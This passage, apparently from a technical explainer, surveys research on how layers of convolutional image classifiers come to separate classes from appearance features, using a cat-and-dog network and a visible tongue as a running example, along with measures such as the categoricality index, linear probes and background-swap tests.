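The same applies to many features besides tongues. With two classes, F_cat is nonzero in only one direction at each point, the direction in which the odds of one class over the other change fastest. A cat and dog classifier therefore doesn't need to be sensitive to changes in pose, lighting or background that don't affect the odds. With M classes, F_cat is nonzero in at most M − 1 directions at each point.

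Under the formula, a layer benefits from no longer responding to tongues only if its sensitivity is limited. If it could respond to tongues without becoming less sensitive to ears, the coding cost would be the same with or without that response. Simulations by Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest that training does reduce useless sensitivity. As they trained a small network on three overlapping classes of points in a plane, its sensitivity in the less useful direction shrank relative to that in the main direction, except where all three classes overlapped and both directions mattered.

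A tongue can also be evidence for a class and still have little effect on the predicted probability. Suppose a visible tongue multiplies the odds of dog by 8. The probability of dog rises from 0.50 to 0.89 for an animal that looks equally like a cat and a dog, but only from 0.99 to 0.999 for an obvious dog. A weak response to an obvious dog's tongue therefore doesn't show that the network never uses tongues as evidence.

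### A peak beside the boundary

The greatest sensitivity need not lie exactly at the boundary. Another way to write the two-class formula is

F_cat(x) = p(x)(1 − p(x)) L′(x)²

where L is the logarithm of the odds. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest at the boundary, but L may change faster on one side of it, and this shifts the peak.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal illustrate the shift with two bell-shaped classes centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. The boundary between the classes lies at about −0.09, where F_cat is 3.74. F_cat peaks at about 0.005, where it is 3.89 and the wider class has a probability of about 0.60. The gap between boundary and peak is about 5% of the distance between the centres, or one to two steps on a continuum of 31 images from one centre to the other.

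In such cases the peak moves towards the class that varies more, but it usually stays close to the boundary unless one class varies far more than the other. A late layer whose distance peaks a step or two from the label change is therefore still consistent with the theory. But if the pixel distance jumps at the same step, that jump would be a simpler explanation for the peak.

### Why the theory doesn't dictate the early layers

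The coding cost applies to the code the network uses to make its decision, which in the cat and dog network is the list of 64 averages. The theory's only rule for the earlier layers is that no layer can contain more information about the class than the layer below it. An early layer that preserves the entire picture, including the tongue, satisfies this rule.

The theory is therefore compatible with both earlier experiments. Distances already peaked at the class boundary in the first hidden layer of the digit networks, but not in that of the cat and dog network. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found experimentally that categorical effects grow stronger with depth, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

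The derivation also assumes that the network learns from the full distribution of images, but the cat and dog network learned from a finite set of photographs. Researchers have to measure what happens between the first layer and the last.

### The rise and fall of low-level information

In *Prune and distill* (2022), Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues measured how much single units reveal about simple properties of the image. They used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and compared it with a copy that had random weights. They sampled 250 units from each layer and recorded their activations for 1,500 photographs.

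For each unit, one study measured four properties of the part of the image inside the unit's receptive field: the average brightness, the contrast, the direction of the main edge, and the directions of the two main edges, which indicate a corner. It then calculated the mutual information between each property and the unit's activation, and divided it by the property's entropy, a measure of how much the property varies. It did the same for the image's class.

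| Property | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Drops sharply in the first layer and keeps falling | Starts high and falls gradually |
| Contrast | Peaks in the 3rd convolutional layer, then falls below the random network | Starts lower than in the trained network |
| Main edge | Peaks in the 5th convolutional layer, then falls below the random network | No such rise and fall |
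| Corner | Peaks in the 5th convolutional layer, then falls more slowly | No such rise and fall |
| Class | Low for about half the depth, then rises, most steeply at the end | No trend |

Training reduces the first layer's information about brightness because it produces filters whose positive and negative weights nearly cancel, as in an edge filter. The nine weights of a random 3×3 filter often don't cancel, so its output depends more on overall brightness.

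Muratore and colleagues then tested whether the later decline came from training or just from wider receptive fields. They built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. In the hybrids, information about contrast kept growing through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer. The hybrids also kept more information about brightness than the fully trained network did. Wider receptive fields alone therefore can't explain the decline, and training must actively remove the information from single units.

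Muratore and colleagues suggest that a network needs contrast to detect edges, edges to detect corners, and corners to detect shapes. Once later layers have the more complex features, the simpler ones may be useless or even harmful. A light tongue in a dark mouth has strong contrast, so its effect could also rise and then fall across the layers.

But contrast means something slightly different at each depth. It describes a few pixels for a unit in an early layer, but for a unit near the end it is an average over most of the picture, to which a tongue contributes little. A decline in single units also doesn't prove that the layer as a whole has lost the information, because many units together can preserve what each reflects only weakly.

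The random network also shows that the early part of the process depends little on training. Muratore and colleagues trained linear classifiers on groups of 100 units to distinguish ten ImageNet classes. These classifiers did better than chance even on the random network. For about the first half of the network's depth, they did almost as well as on the trained one, but in the second half they did better on the trained network.

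### From light and dark to animals and classes

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) studied how the codes in each layer of ResNet152, a 152-layer ImageNet classifier, group photographs. They used 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and estimated how densely each layer's codes were packed around the code for each image.

They then looked for density peaks, which are crowded regions separated by sparser ones, and merged two peaks if the dip between them was too shallow to be statistically reliable. The procedure doesn't use the labels, so any match between peaks and classes comes from the code itself.

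| Layer | Density peaks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two main peaks | Light images and dark images |
| 34 | One | All images together |
| 97 to 142 | Two main peaks | Mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 145 to 148 | Many smaller peaks | Groups such as dogs, insects, birds and ships, and some single classes |
| 152 | About one per class | Single classes |

At the input, the images divide into light and dark, a large difference unrelated to class. This division is gone before the first division by content appears. At layer 34, the images in the centre were mostly simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on an almost uniform background. One of them was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images.

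The division into animals and artifacts is much less clean than the table suggests. Doimo and colleagues scored how well the peaks matched this division, with 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. The score reached only 0.22 at layer 142, even though the two main peaks contained 97% of the images.

The share of an image's nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class was only 10% at layer 142, then rose to 72% over the last ten or so layers. Cats and dogs are both animals, so this network would mostly separate them very late. The cat and dog network has only six convolutional layers and one distinction to learn, so it may never form such intermediate groups.

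Classes that share a peak often look alike. Most birds, for example, have a similar outline, so grouping by class could partly be grouping by shape. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used pictures in which shape and category varied independently. Every network tested still had information about category that did not depend on shape, and this information was strongest in the final fully connected layer.

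### Information that builds up before the peaks appear

Information about class becomes available gradually, even though class peaks appear suddenly. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) trained linear probes on the layers of ResNet152. Their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily with depth, while their accuracy in telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124.

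A probe can find a direction that separates the classes even if other differences between the images are much larger, but a density peak forms only when images of one class lie closer to one another than to the rest. Similarly, neural distance along a continuum peaks at the class boundary only if the change of class alters the code more than the other changes do. The change of class can be present in the code of many earlier layers without producing this peak.

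Pooling contributes to the abrupt change. At the last average pooling layer of ResNet152, only 31% of an image's nearest neighbours stayed the same, and the peaks for single classes appeared there. In the layers before pooling, Doimo compared the codes position by position, so two photographs of the same breed could be far apart because one dog stood on the left and the other on the right. Convolutional codes therefore cluster less by class than pooled ones, even when both contain the same evidence about the class. The probes did not show this change because Doimo averaged each channel over all positions before training them.

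The neighbours also changed greatly at the very start, with only about 20% of an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space remaining so in the first layer. This can be consistent with the evidence that early layers follow the input, because a modest distortion can affect the two measurements differently. Among 90,000 photographs, many lie at almost the same distance from any given one, so a modest distortion can replace most of its nearest neighbours. On a continuum, one step may be several times as large as another, and the same distortion would not change which step is larger.

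Two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG19, changed much as ResNet152 did, with peaks developing only near the end. In a Vision Transformer, the change was more gradual, and some peaks for single classes formed about halfway through. In iGPT, which learned to predict pixels without labels, the share of neighbours from the same class reached 35% in the middle and fell to zero at the end. Depth alone therefore doesn't produce a representation organized by class.

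### Interactions gained and forgotten

Density peaks show which images a layer groups together, but not which parts of a picture count as evidence for its class. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, traced that evidence from layer to layer by measuring interactions between image patches. For two patches A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

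Here v is the logarithm of the odds of the correct class when only the listed patches are visible and average values replace the others. Suppose v is 0 with nothing visible, 1 with only the muzzle, 0.5 with only an ear, and 2.3 with both. The interaction is 2.3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.8, the extra evidence from seeing the muzzle and ear together. For larger sets of patches, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all their subsets in the same way. A related formula covers cases where any one of several patches is enough.

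A middle layer has no class score, so Cheng and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer's code and used the probe's score as v. They compared each interaction with its counterpart in the final output. If an interaction is 0.8 in the middle layer and 0.5 in the final output, 0.5 is shared and 0.3 is forgotten. If it grows from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.5 is shared and 0.3 is new. If the two values have opposite signs, nothing is shared.

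This method was applied to several image classifiers and two language models. In the image classifiers, only a few interactions had a substantial effect on the output, about 22 per image for handwritten digits and about 46 for small colour photographs. Early and middle layers usually acquired most of the interactions used in the final output, along with many that were not. Later layers mainly removed the unused ones. In ResNet-20, the later layers removed interactions between many patches and added almost no new interactions.

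Simple interactions between a few patches were more likely than complex ones to appear in different networks trained for the same task. They also changed less when Cheng and colleagues added slight noise to the images. Many of the complex interactions that later layers removed were therefore probably specific to one network or unstable.

A tongue could be part of such a forgotten interaction if, for example, a probe on a middle layer used a tongue next to a muzzle as evidence for "dog" but the final output gave that combination no weight. But an interaction found this way depends on the probe as well as the layer, and the network's later layers may never have used it. A tongue that greatly changes the code but doesn't help any probe predict the class would not appear in the results.

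Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues show more concretely how features combine in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021). They sorted the activity at each position into recurring patterns, called visual words, and estimated which patterns in one layer make a given pattern in a later layer more likely. In one example, patterns for a monkey's eye and a monkey's face in a lower layer accounted for a pattern for the monkey's face in a higher layer. A layer can thus contribute to a class through parts that would not identify the class by themselves.

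### What the late layers keep

Networks that recognize faces provide strong evidence that information unrelated to class can remain through to the end of the network. Each class is one person, who looks very different from the front and from the side. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* recorded a network's responses to 25 people, each seen from eight angles. In the middle layers, the responses were grouped mainly by angle, so responses to two people seen from the same side could be more similar than responses to one person seen from two sides.

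In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested whether head angle could be predicted from the 512 units in the second-to-last layer of another face network. They used 22,357 images of 3,531 people. The units' outputs identified people almost perfectly, but a linear formula could also use them to predict the horizontal angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. A linear classifier predicted gender correctly for 91.1% of the images.

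The gender result is weaker evidence because each person in the data has one gender label, so a code that identifies people will tend to reveal that label too. The angle is a better test because it varies between pictures of the same person and doesn't help identify them.

On average, identity accounted for 69.1% of the variation in a unit's response and the angle for 0.2%. The network could still identify people well with 16 randomly chosen units, but predicting the angle accurately took nearly half of the 512 units. With 32 units, predictions of the angle were no better than chance.

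A feature can therefore nearly vanish from the neural distance and still be present in the code. Suppose that a tongue shifts each of the 64 averages in the cat and dog network, after scaling to length 1, up or down by 0.01. The neural distance is then ½ × 64 × 0.01², or 0.0032, too small to see next to a peak of 0.30 at the class boundary. If each value also varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.02, one unit has a d′ of 0.5, enough to detect the tongue about 60% of the time. All 64 units together have a d′ of 4, which raises detection to about 98%.

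Global average pooling discards an animal's position but not its size. A dog that appears twice as wide and twice as tall covers four times as many positions, so the averages of the channels that respond to dogs can rise a lot. If these averages all rise by the same factor, the neural distance stays at zero, even though a probe could estimate the dog's size from the strength of the response.

A classifier of cats and dogs may discard more information than a face network, because it separates only two classes and has 64 units, whereas a face network distinguishes thousands of people with 512. But the flat curve at the tongue in the classifier's last hidden layer shows only that the tongue changes the layer's activations very little compared with a change of class. A probe trained on that layer's activations for many animals, with and without visible tongues, could still detect the tongue.

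## Testing whether a separation concerns class or appearance

If the dogs in a collection mostly stand on grass and the cats mostly lie on sofas, a layer that responds only to green will separate many of the dogs from the cats. A separation concerns class only if it still follows the labels when colour, outline, background and similar features vary independently of the labels.

The tests below run from weakest to strongest. Comparing distances shows whether images of one class lie closer together than images of different classes. A linear probe can find class information that this comparison misses. Images in which class and appearance vary independently can show whether that information depends on a feature such as colour or shape.

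### The categoricality index

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal introduced the categoricality index to score how far a layer's distances between images of different classes differ from its distances within a class. A researcher calculates it for one layer as follows:

1. Draw random pairs of images from the same class and measure the neural distance of each pair.
2. Do the same for random pairs of images from different classes.
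3. For every distance d, find the share of within-class pairs that are at most d apart, and the same share for the between-class pairs.
4. Take the largest difference between the two shares.

The result is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how much two sets of numbers differ. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose four within-class pairs have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four between-class pairs have distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

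| Distance d | Within-class pairs up to d | Between-class pairs up to d | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The largest difference is 0.75, so the index is 0.75.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, use a simpler score based on averages:

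category clustering index = (across − within) / (across + within)

Here "across" is the average distance between images of different classes, and "within" is the average distance between images of the same class. The averages in the example are 0.525 and 0.25, so the score is 0.275/0.775, or about 0.35. The score is close to 0 if the layer doesn't group images by class, and its maximum is 1.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal object that averages don't show how much the two sets of distances overlap. If the within-class distances were 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the between-class distances 0.5, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.55, both averages would be the same as before, and Mehrer's index would still be 0.35. But every between-class distance would now be larger than every within-class distance, so the categoricality index would rise to 1.

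The categoricality index also depends only on the order of the distances. This is useful for comparing layers, because the scale of their distances can vary for reasons unrelated to class. Replacing each cosine distance in the first example with the corresponding angle leaves the categoricality index at 0.75 but lowers Mehrer's index from 0.35 to 0.20.

The categoricality index, however, stops rising once the two sets no longer overlap, even if they move farther apart. It also has no sign, so if the two sets in the first example changed places, it would still be 0.75, even though images of the same class would now lie farther apart than images of different classes. Mehrer's index would change to −0.35, and the negative sign would show the reversal, so both indices are worth calculating.

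Small samples can give high scores by chance. With four pairs of each kind and no real difference between them, the index would reach 0.75 or more about 23% of the time. With 1,000 independent pairs of each kind, the number that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used, it would average about 0.04 by chance. The untrained twin is a better baseline than zero or 0.04, because its score also includes any similarity in brightness or outline that random filters preserve.

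### Scores for digits and photographs

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first calculated the index for two kinds of network trained on handwritten digits. One was a perceptron with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The other had four convolutional layers, with max pooling after every two, followed by a fully connected layer of 128 units. They trained each network ten times and took the pairs from the test images.

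All three hidden layers of the perceptron grouped the digits by class, and deeper layers did so more strongly. In the convolutional network, the score rose from the untrained twin's level in the first layer to its highest value in the fully connected layer. Even the perceptron's first hidden layer scored higher than the convolutional layers.

These networks had more dropout (random noise during training) in their deeper layers, which could have caused the index to rise with depth. To check this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained the networks again without dropout. The index still rose with depth, though slightly less steeply.

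For photographs, they used VGG16 and ImageNet images that the network had not seen in training. The untrained VGG16 scored about the same at every layer. In the trained network, the first convolutional layers scored about the same as in the untrained one, the middle layers somewhat higher, and the last convolutional layers much higher. The last two fully connected layers scored highest.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random between-class pair is more likely to contain two very different things, such as a dog and a truck, than two breeds of dog. A middle layer could therefore score higher by separating animals from vehicles, even if it doesn't separate cats from dogs. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal report no index for the cat and dog network, where every between-class pair would contain one cat and one dog.

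The index should also be calculated for several trained copies of a network, because late layers can differ greatly from one training run to the next. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate. They measured the distance between every pair of 1,000 test images in each copy. In the last layer, the distances in one copy accounted for an average of 44% of the variation in another copy's distances. For distances between the average codes of the ten classes, the figure was 88%.

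Training therefore determines how classes are arranged much more firmly than how individual pictures are arranged within a class. For example, two trained copies could separate dogs from cats equally well but differ in how far apart they place a dog with a visible tongue and one without.

### What a probe can find

A layer with a low index can still have class information. In the invented layer from the first section, the pink unit is 5 with a visible tongue and 0 without, and the ear unit is 1 for dogs and 4 for cats. If half the animals in each class show their tongues, half the within-class pairs are 0 apart in straight-line distance and the other half are 5 apart. Half the between-class pairs are 3 apart and the other half are about 5.8 apart.

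The categoricality index of this layer is only 0.5, because the tongue causes so much variation within each class. Yet a linear probe could name every animal correctly by using the ear unit and giving the pink unit a weight of zero. For a layer code h, a probe calculates

class probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

where training sets the weights W and the constants b.

Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The error rate was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so even the first block's output contained some usable class information. To limit the number of weights, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image before training the probes, so the early probes could use how much of an edge or colour was in the picture, but not where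 it was.

Limiting the number of weights in a probe matters most in early layers. The first convolutional layer of the cat and dog network produces more than two million numbers per image, while the database has only 25,000 photographs. A probe with a weight for each of these numbers could fit the training photographs perfectly even if their labels were random, so only its accuracy on new photographs is informative.

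Like the index, this test needs a comparison with an untrained copy of the network. Alain and Bengio also put probes on a convolutional network for digits before training it. The probes' error rate fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% on the outputs of the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A probe can therefore do better on a layer than on the pixels even when the network is untrained.

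### Probes that succeed for the wrong reason

Probes are better than the index at finding class information, but just as likely to find something that merely accompanies the class. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how severe this problem can be, using a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they trained a probe on 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not.

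They then looked for the horse probe's false positives, pictures it classified as containing a horse when they did not. They trained a second probe to separate 50 of these from ordinary pictures without horses. None of the second probe's training pictures contained a horse, so it could learn only features that tend to appear with horses or resemble them.

When tested on pictures with and without the object, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate on average and those trained on false positives were 74% accurate. Guessing would give 50%. The two probes for the same object also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that correlate with the object.

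A false positive for "horse" could be an empty field or a cow, and a cow shares more than scenery with a horse, so the 74% doesn't measure background alone. But it shows that high accuracy can't establish what a probe has learned. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking which part of the picture the probe relies on and whether that part matches the object. They also found that probes usually matched the intended object better if they didn't depend on its position in the picture and if their responses lined up with its location.

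Probes for language models have a similar problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did badly on negated statements, so they had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not in general. The paper argues that probes are still useful, because a probe's success shows that a code contains information correlated with the property, and the failure of every probe is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the code lacks such information.

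### Swapping the background

Testing a probe on pictures where a feature does not correlate with the class can show whether the probe relies on that feature. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*, though they tested whole classifiers instead of probes. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds and vehicles, and made several altered versions of each picture.

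Classifiers trained on pictures with the object removed were about 40–50% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing, so the background alone contains a lot of information about the class.

To measure how much ordinary classifiers use this information, Xiao and colleagues cut out each object and pasted it onto another background. The new background came from a picture of the same class in one test set and from a picture of a random class in the other. Both sets contain the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of a mismatched background. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds for classifiers trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for those trained on all of ImageNet.

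The same pairs of test sets would work for a probe on any layer. If an early-layer probe for telling cats from dogs drops to 50% accuracy when backgrounds are random, it was probably using backgrounds such as sofas and lawns. If its accuracy stays the same, the background is an unlikely explanation, but fur colour and ear shape are still possible.

Another option is to remove the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) cuts out objects and places them on black, white or random noise. The noise has stronger coarse variation than fine variation, as natural photographs do. Using all three is sensible because a dark dog has a strong outline on white, which early filters respond to, but may have hardly any outline on black.

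### Separating shape from class

Outline is harder to separate from class than background is, because most members of a class share it. Zeman and colleagues separated the two by choosing objects that look alike but belong to different classes. Their first set contained 32 grayscale pictures, half of them animals. In each half, some objects were long and thin and others compact, so a slug could match a wooden spoon, and a guinea pig a squash. The second set contained 54 pictures in six classes (animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools), with nine shapes in each class.

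They first checked that simple image properties could not predict the class. A classifier that used only a coarse summary of the edges in each picture identified the shape group 87.5% of the time in the first set and 69% in the second. It identified the class 37.5% and 10% of the time, below the 50% and 17% expected from guessing.

People then arranged the pictures by similarity, once by shape and once by class. Zeman and colleagues correlated these judgements with the distances between the pictures' codes in each layer of four ImageNet classifiers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the distances in a layer put all pairs of pictures in the same order as people's judgements did. In the first set of pictures, the shape and class judgements had a correlation of 0.48 with each other, so Zeman and colleagues removed the overlap statistically. In the second set, the two kinds of judgement were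 almost uncorrelated.

In the first layers, the correlation with shape was between 0.12 and 0.24 for the first set and between 0.24 and 0.36 for the second. The correlation with class was too small to distinguish from chance, and it stayed near that level through most of each network. It rose in the last few layers and was highest in the final one:

| Network | Shape, first set | Class, first set | Shape, second set | Class, second set |
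|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

(The paper is inconsistent about ResNet50. Its text says that the final correlation with class in the first set was at least 0.34 in every network, but its table gives 0.22.)

Overall shape can't explain the class correlations in the final layers, because the pictures were chosen to rule it out. But CaffeNet still represented shape more strongly than class in both sets. A late layer can therefore group pictures by appearance as well as class.

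These pictures also don't control for other aspects of appearance. A guinea pig has fur and a squash doesn't, so a layer could separate them by texture. Showing that a separation is independent of shape therefore doesn't show that it is independent of appearance, and each further feature needs its own control.

Verosky and Cheung (2024), in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, controlled more of these features. They used grayscale pictures of round and elongated animals and objects, adjusted so that pictures with the same overall shape had similar image statistics. Two differently trained versions of ResNet-50 still told animals from objects with 92–98% accuracy. As in the study by Zeman and colleagues, codes organised by shape appeared in earlier layers than codes organised by class.

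However, when Verosky and Cheung removed either the fine or the coarse detail from the pictures, accuracy fell to 53–80% and the codes became strongly organised by shape in all layers. The separation by class therefore depended on visual detail that remained after their matching. A network receives only pixels, so every class separation rests on some aspect of appearance. A controlled set can show only that the separation doesn't rest on the features the set controls.

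### Image triplets

Matching pictures by hand is slow, and Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Face Look Like a Hat*, automated the search. They looked for triplets, each with a root image and two others to compare with it. For a given layer, they calculated

D = similarity(root, image 1) − similarity(root, image 2)

where similarity is the correlation between two layer codes. D is positive if image 1 is more like the root, and negative if image 2 is.

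D was calculated in two layers of VGG-16, the third pooling layer and the final fully connected layer. In most triplets of photographs, both layers favour the same image, because objects of one class tend to share colours and textures. The search program therefore picked triplets in which the two layers were equally likely to favour the same image or different ones, which reduced the correlation between the two values of D to 0.13.

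Seventeen people then judged which of the two images was more similar to the root, in 300 trials each. Their choices followed similarity in the final layer most closely, but similarity in the pooling layer had a separate effect. People were less likely to choose the image closer to the root in the final layer if the other image was closer in the pooling layer. So low-level resemblance also influenced human judgements, separately from class.

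To test the tongue, the root could be a dog with its tongue out, image 1 another dog with its mouth shut, and image 2 a cat with its tongue out. If the root's similarity in an early layer were 0.70 to image 1 and 0.78 to image 2 (invented values), D would be −0.08, so the root would be more similar to the cat with the matching tongue. If the similarities in a late layer were 0.95 and 0.20, D would be 0.75, so the root would be more similar to the other dog.

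Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used the network's own layers to define low-level and high-level similarity. Their triplets therefore aren't independent evidence that the pooling layer represents appearance and the final layer represents class. To test this, a researcher would have to choose triplets by their labels and by whether a tongue is visible, as in this example, before calculating D.

### When a local feature is evidence for the class

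A local feature such as a tongue, which we have so far treated as something to control for, can also be evidence for a class. A classifier can classify many images correctly using local features alone.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced classifiers called BagNets. A BagNet divides an image into small overlapping patches, calculates the evidence for each class in each patch separately, and averages the results without regard to where the patches are. With patches of 17×17 pixels, the correct class was among its five best guesses 80.5% of the time, which matched AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With patches of 33×33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%.

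The patches with the strongest evidence were often parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, but some showed something else. As in the SUMMIT study, Brendel and Bethge found that the fingers of people holding the fish counted as evidence for the tench, since fingers help to identify it within ImageNet.

Ordinary classifiers share some of this behaviour. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept small textures but destroyed the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures hard to recognize. VGG-16 also added up evidence from image parts more than 30 pixels apart almost as if the parts were independent. Deeper networks treated the parts less independently.

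Local evidence can be shape as well as texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in test images and measured how much performance fell. The classifiers relied most on local shape, such as the outline of a small part. However, according to the paper, suppression reduces a feature without eliminating it, and shape, texture and colour are too closely connected to separate completely.

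The cat and dog network is close to a BagNet. With the filter sizes assumed earlier, each unit before the final averaging covers only a 36×36-pixel patch. If the decision step is a weighted sum followed by softmax, as is usual, each patch adds its own evidence for cat or dog regardless of the rest of the picture, so the network can use only local evidence. A 25-pixel tongue fits inside one patch together with part of the mouth, so the last layers can respond to it despite its small size.

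### Class information in early layers

A BagNet uses small patches but processes them through many layers, so its success doesn't show that the early layers of a network can recognize objects. Two other studies give more direct evidence on whether they can.

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, trained linear classifiers on individual layers of ImageNet networks. The classifiers on early layers separated broad groups of classes almost as well as the output layer did, but distinguishing similar classes required deeper layers. AlexNet, for example, separated dogs from other classes but often confused one breed with another.

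Alsallakh and colleagues then trained a new version of AlexNet with extra outputs on its convolutional layers. The first layer had to sort images into only three broad groups, and each later layer into more. Encouraging early layers to separate broad groups helped the final classification. The share of images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%, even with the extra outputs removed after training.

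Other researchers might call some of this early information appearance. Alsallakh and colleagues found that many groups shared shapes, poses or backgrounds. Backgrounds mattered for fish and geological formations, and colour was important for food. When they converted the test photographs to grayscale, the network's precision for fruit fell by 60 percentage points. A strawberry's red colour is part of its appearance and also good evidence that it is a strawberry.

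In *Object recognition in primates*, Quaia and Krauzlis (2024) tested how much an early stage of vision could achieve without learned filters. They modeled simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with 7,088 fixed filters that respond to bars and edges at four orientations and four scales. A ReLU-like step removed the negative responses, and a trained linear classifier used a weighted sum of the rest to classify pictures as containing a face or not.

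The pictures varied in size by up to half and in orientation by up to 45° in either direction. The V1 model was 89% accurate on a plain gray background and 82% accurate on blurred scenes. AlexNet, with a new linear classifier on its last feature layer, was 99% accurate on the blurred scenes. The V1 model did little better than guessing at telling male from female faces under the same conditions.

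Quaia and Krauzlis matched the average brightness and contrast of the two sets, so the model could not use either average to tell them apart. But faces resemble one another in shape much more than a mixture of animals, fruit and tools does, which they think is a likely reason for the model's success. The filters were also much larger than those in a typical first convolutional layer. The smallest had a wavelength of 32 pixels, so a single filter could respond to an eye or the edge of a jaw.

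These results are compatible with the low categoricality of the first convolutional layers, because a linear classifier can combine thousands of weak clues that barely affect the overall distance between two codes. Such clues are enough for some broad distinctions. Whether they are enough to tell cats from dogs depends on the pictures, and a probe on the first layers of the cat and dog network could settle the question.

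### Whether a tongue is evidence for a dog

Visible tongues may be more common in photographs of dogs than of cats, but Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal don't report how often tongues appear in their training photographs. Someone would have to count them before concluding that a visible tongue is irrelevant to class.

A feature can be strong evidence when it is present and still contribute little to overall accuracy. Suppose a tongue is visible in 24% of the dog photographs and 3% of the cat photographs, and there are equal numbers of each. A visible tongue then multiplies the odds of dog by 24/3, or 8. But a classifier that labeled every photograph with a visible tongue "dog" and every other photograph "cat" would be right only 60.5% of the time, because most of the dog photographs show no tongue.

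To separate the tongue from the class, a researcher could sort test photographs into four equal groups: dogs with and without visible tongues, and cats with and without them. The average neural distances between pairs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same tongue status | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Same class, different tongue status | 0.34 | 0.06 |
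| Different class, same tongue status | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Different class, different tongue status | 0.35 | 0.61 |

Changing the class adds 0.01 to the distance in the early layer and 0.55 in the late layer. Changing whether the tongue is visible adds 0.04 in the early layer and 0.01 in the late layer. With such results, the early layer would respond more to the tongue than to the class, and the late layer would respond almost entirely to the class. Visible tongues are equally common among the dogs and cats in this set, so they can't explain the separation by class. Backgrounds still could, unless the researcher balanced them too.

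Even a small distance in the late layer wouldn't prove that the tongue has no effect on the label. In the cat and dog network, the change in the log odds of dog is

change in log odds = Σₖ (w_dog,ₖ − w_cat,ₖ) Δaₖ

where Δaₖ is the change in the average of map k, and the two w's are the weights that connect it to the classes. The previous section had an invented tongue that raised one average by 0.11. If the difference between that map's weights were 10, the log odds would rise by 1.1 and the odds would triple. For an obvious dog, the probability would still hardly change, so the edit test should record log odds as well as probabilities.

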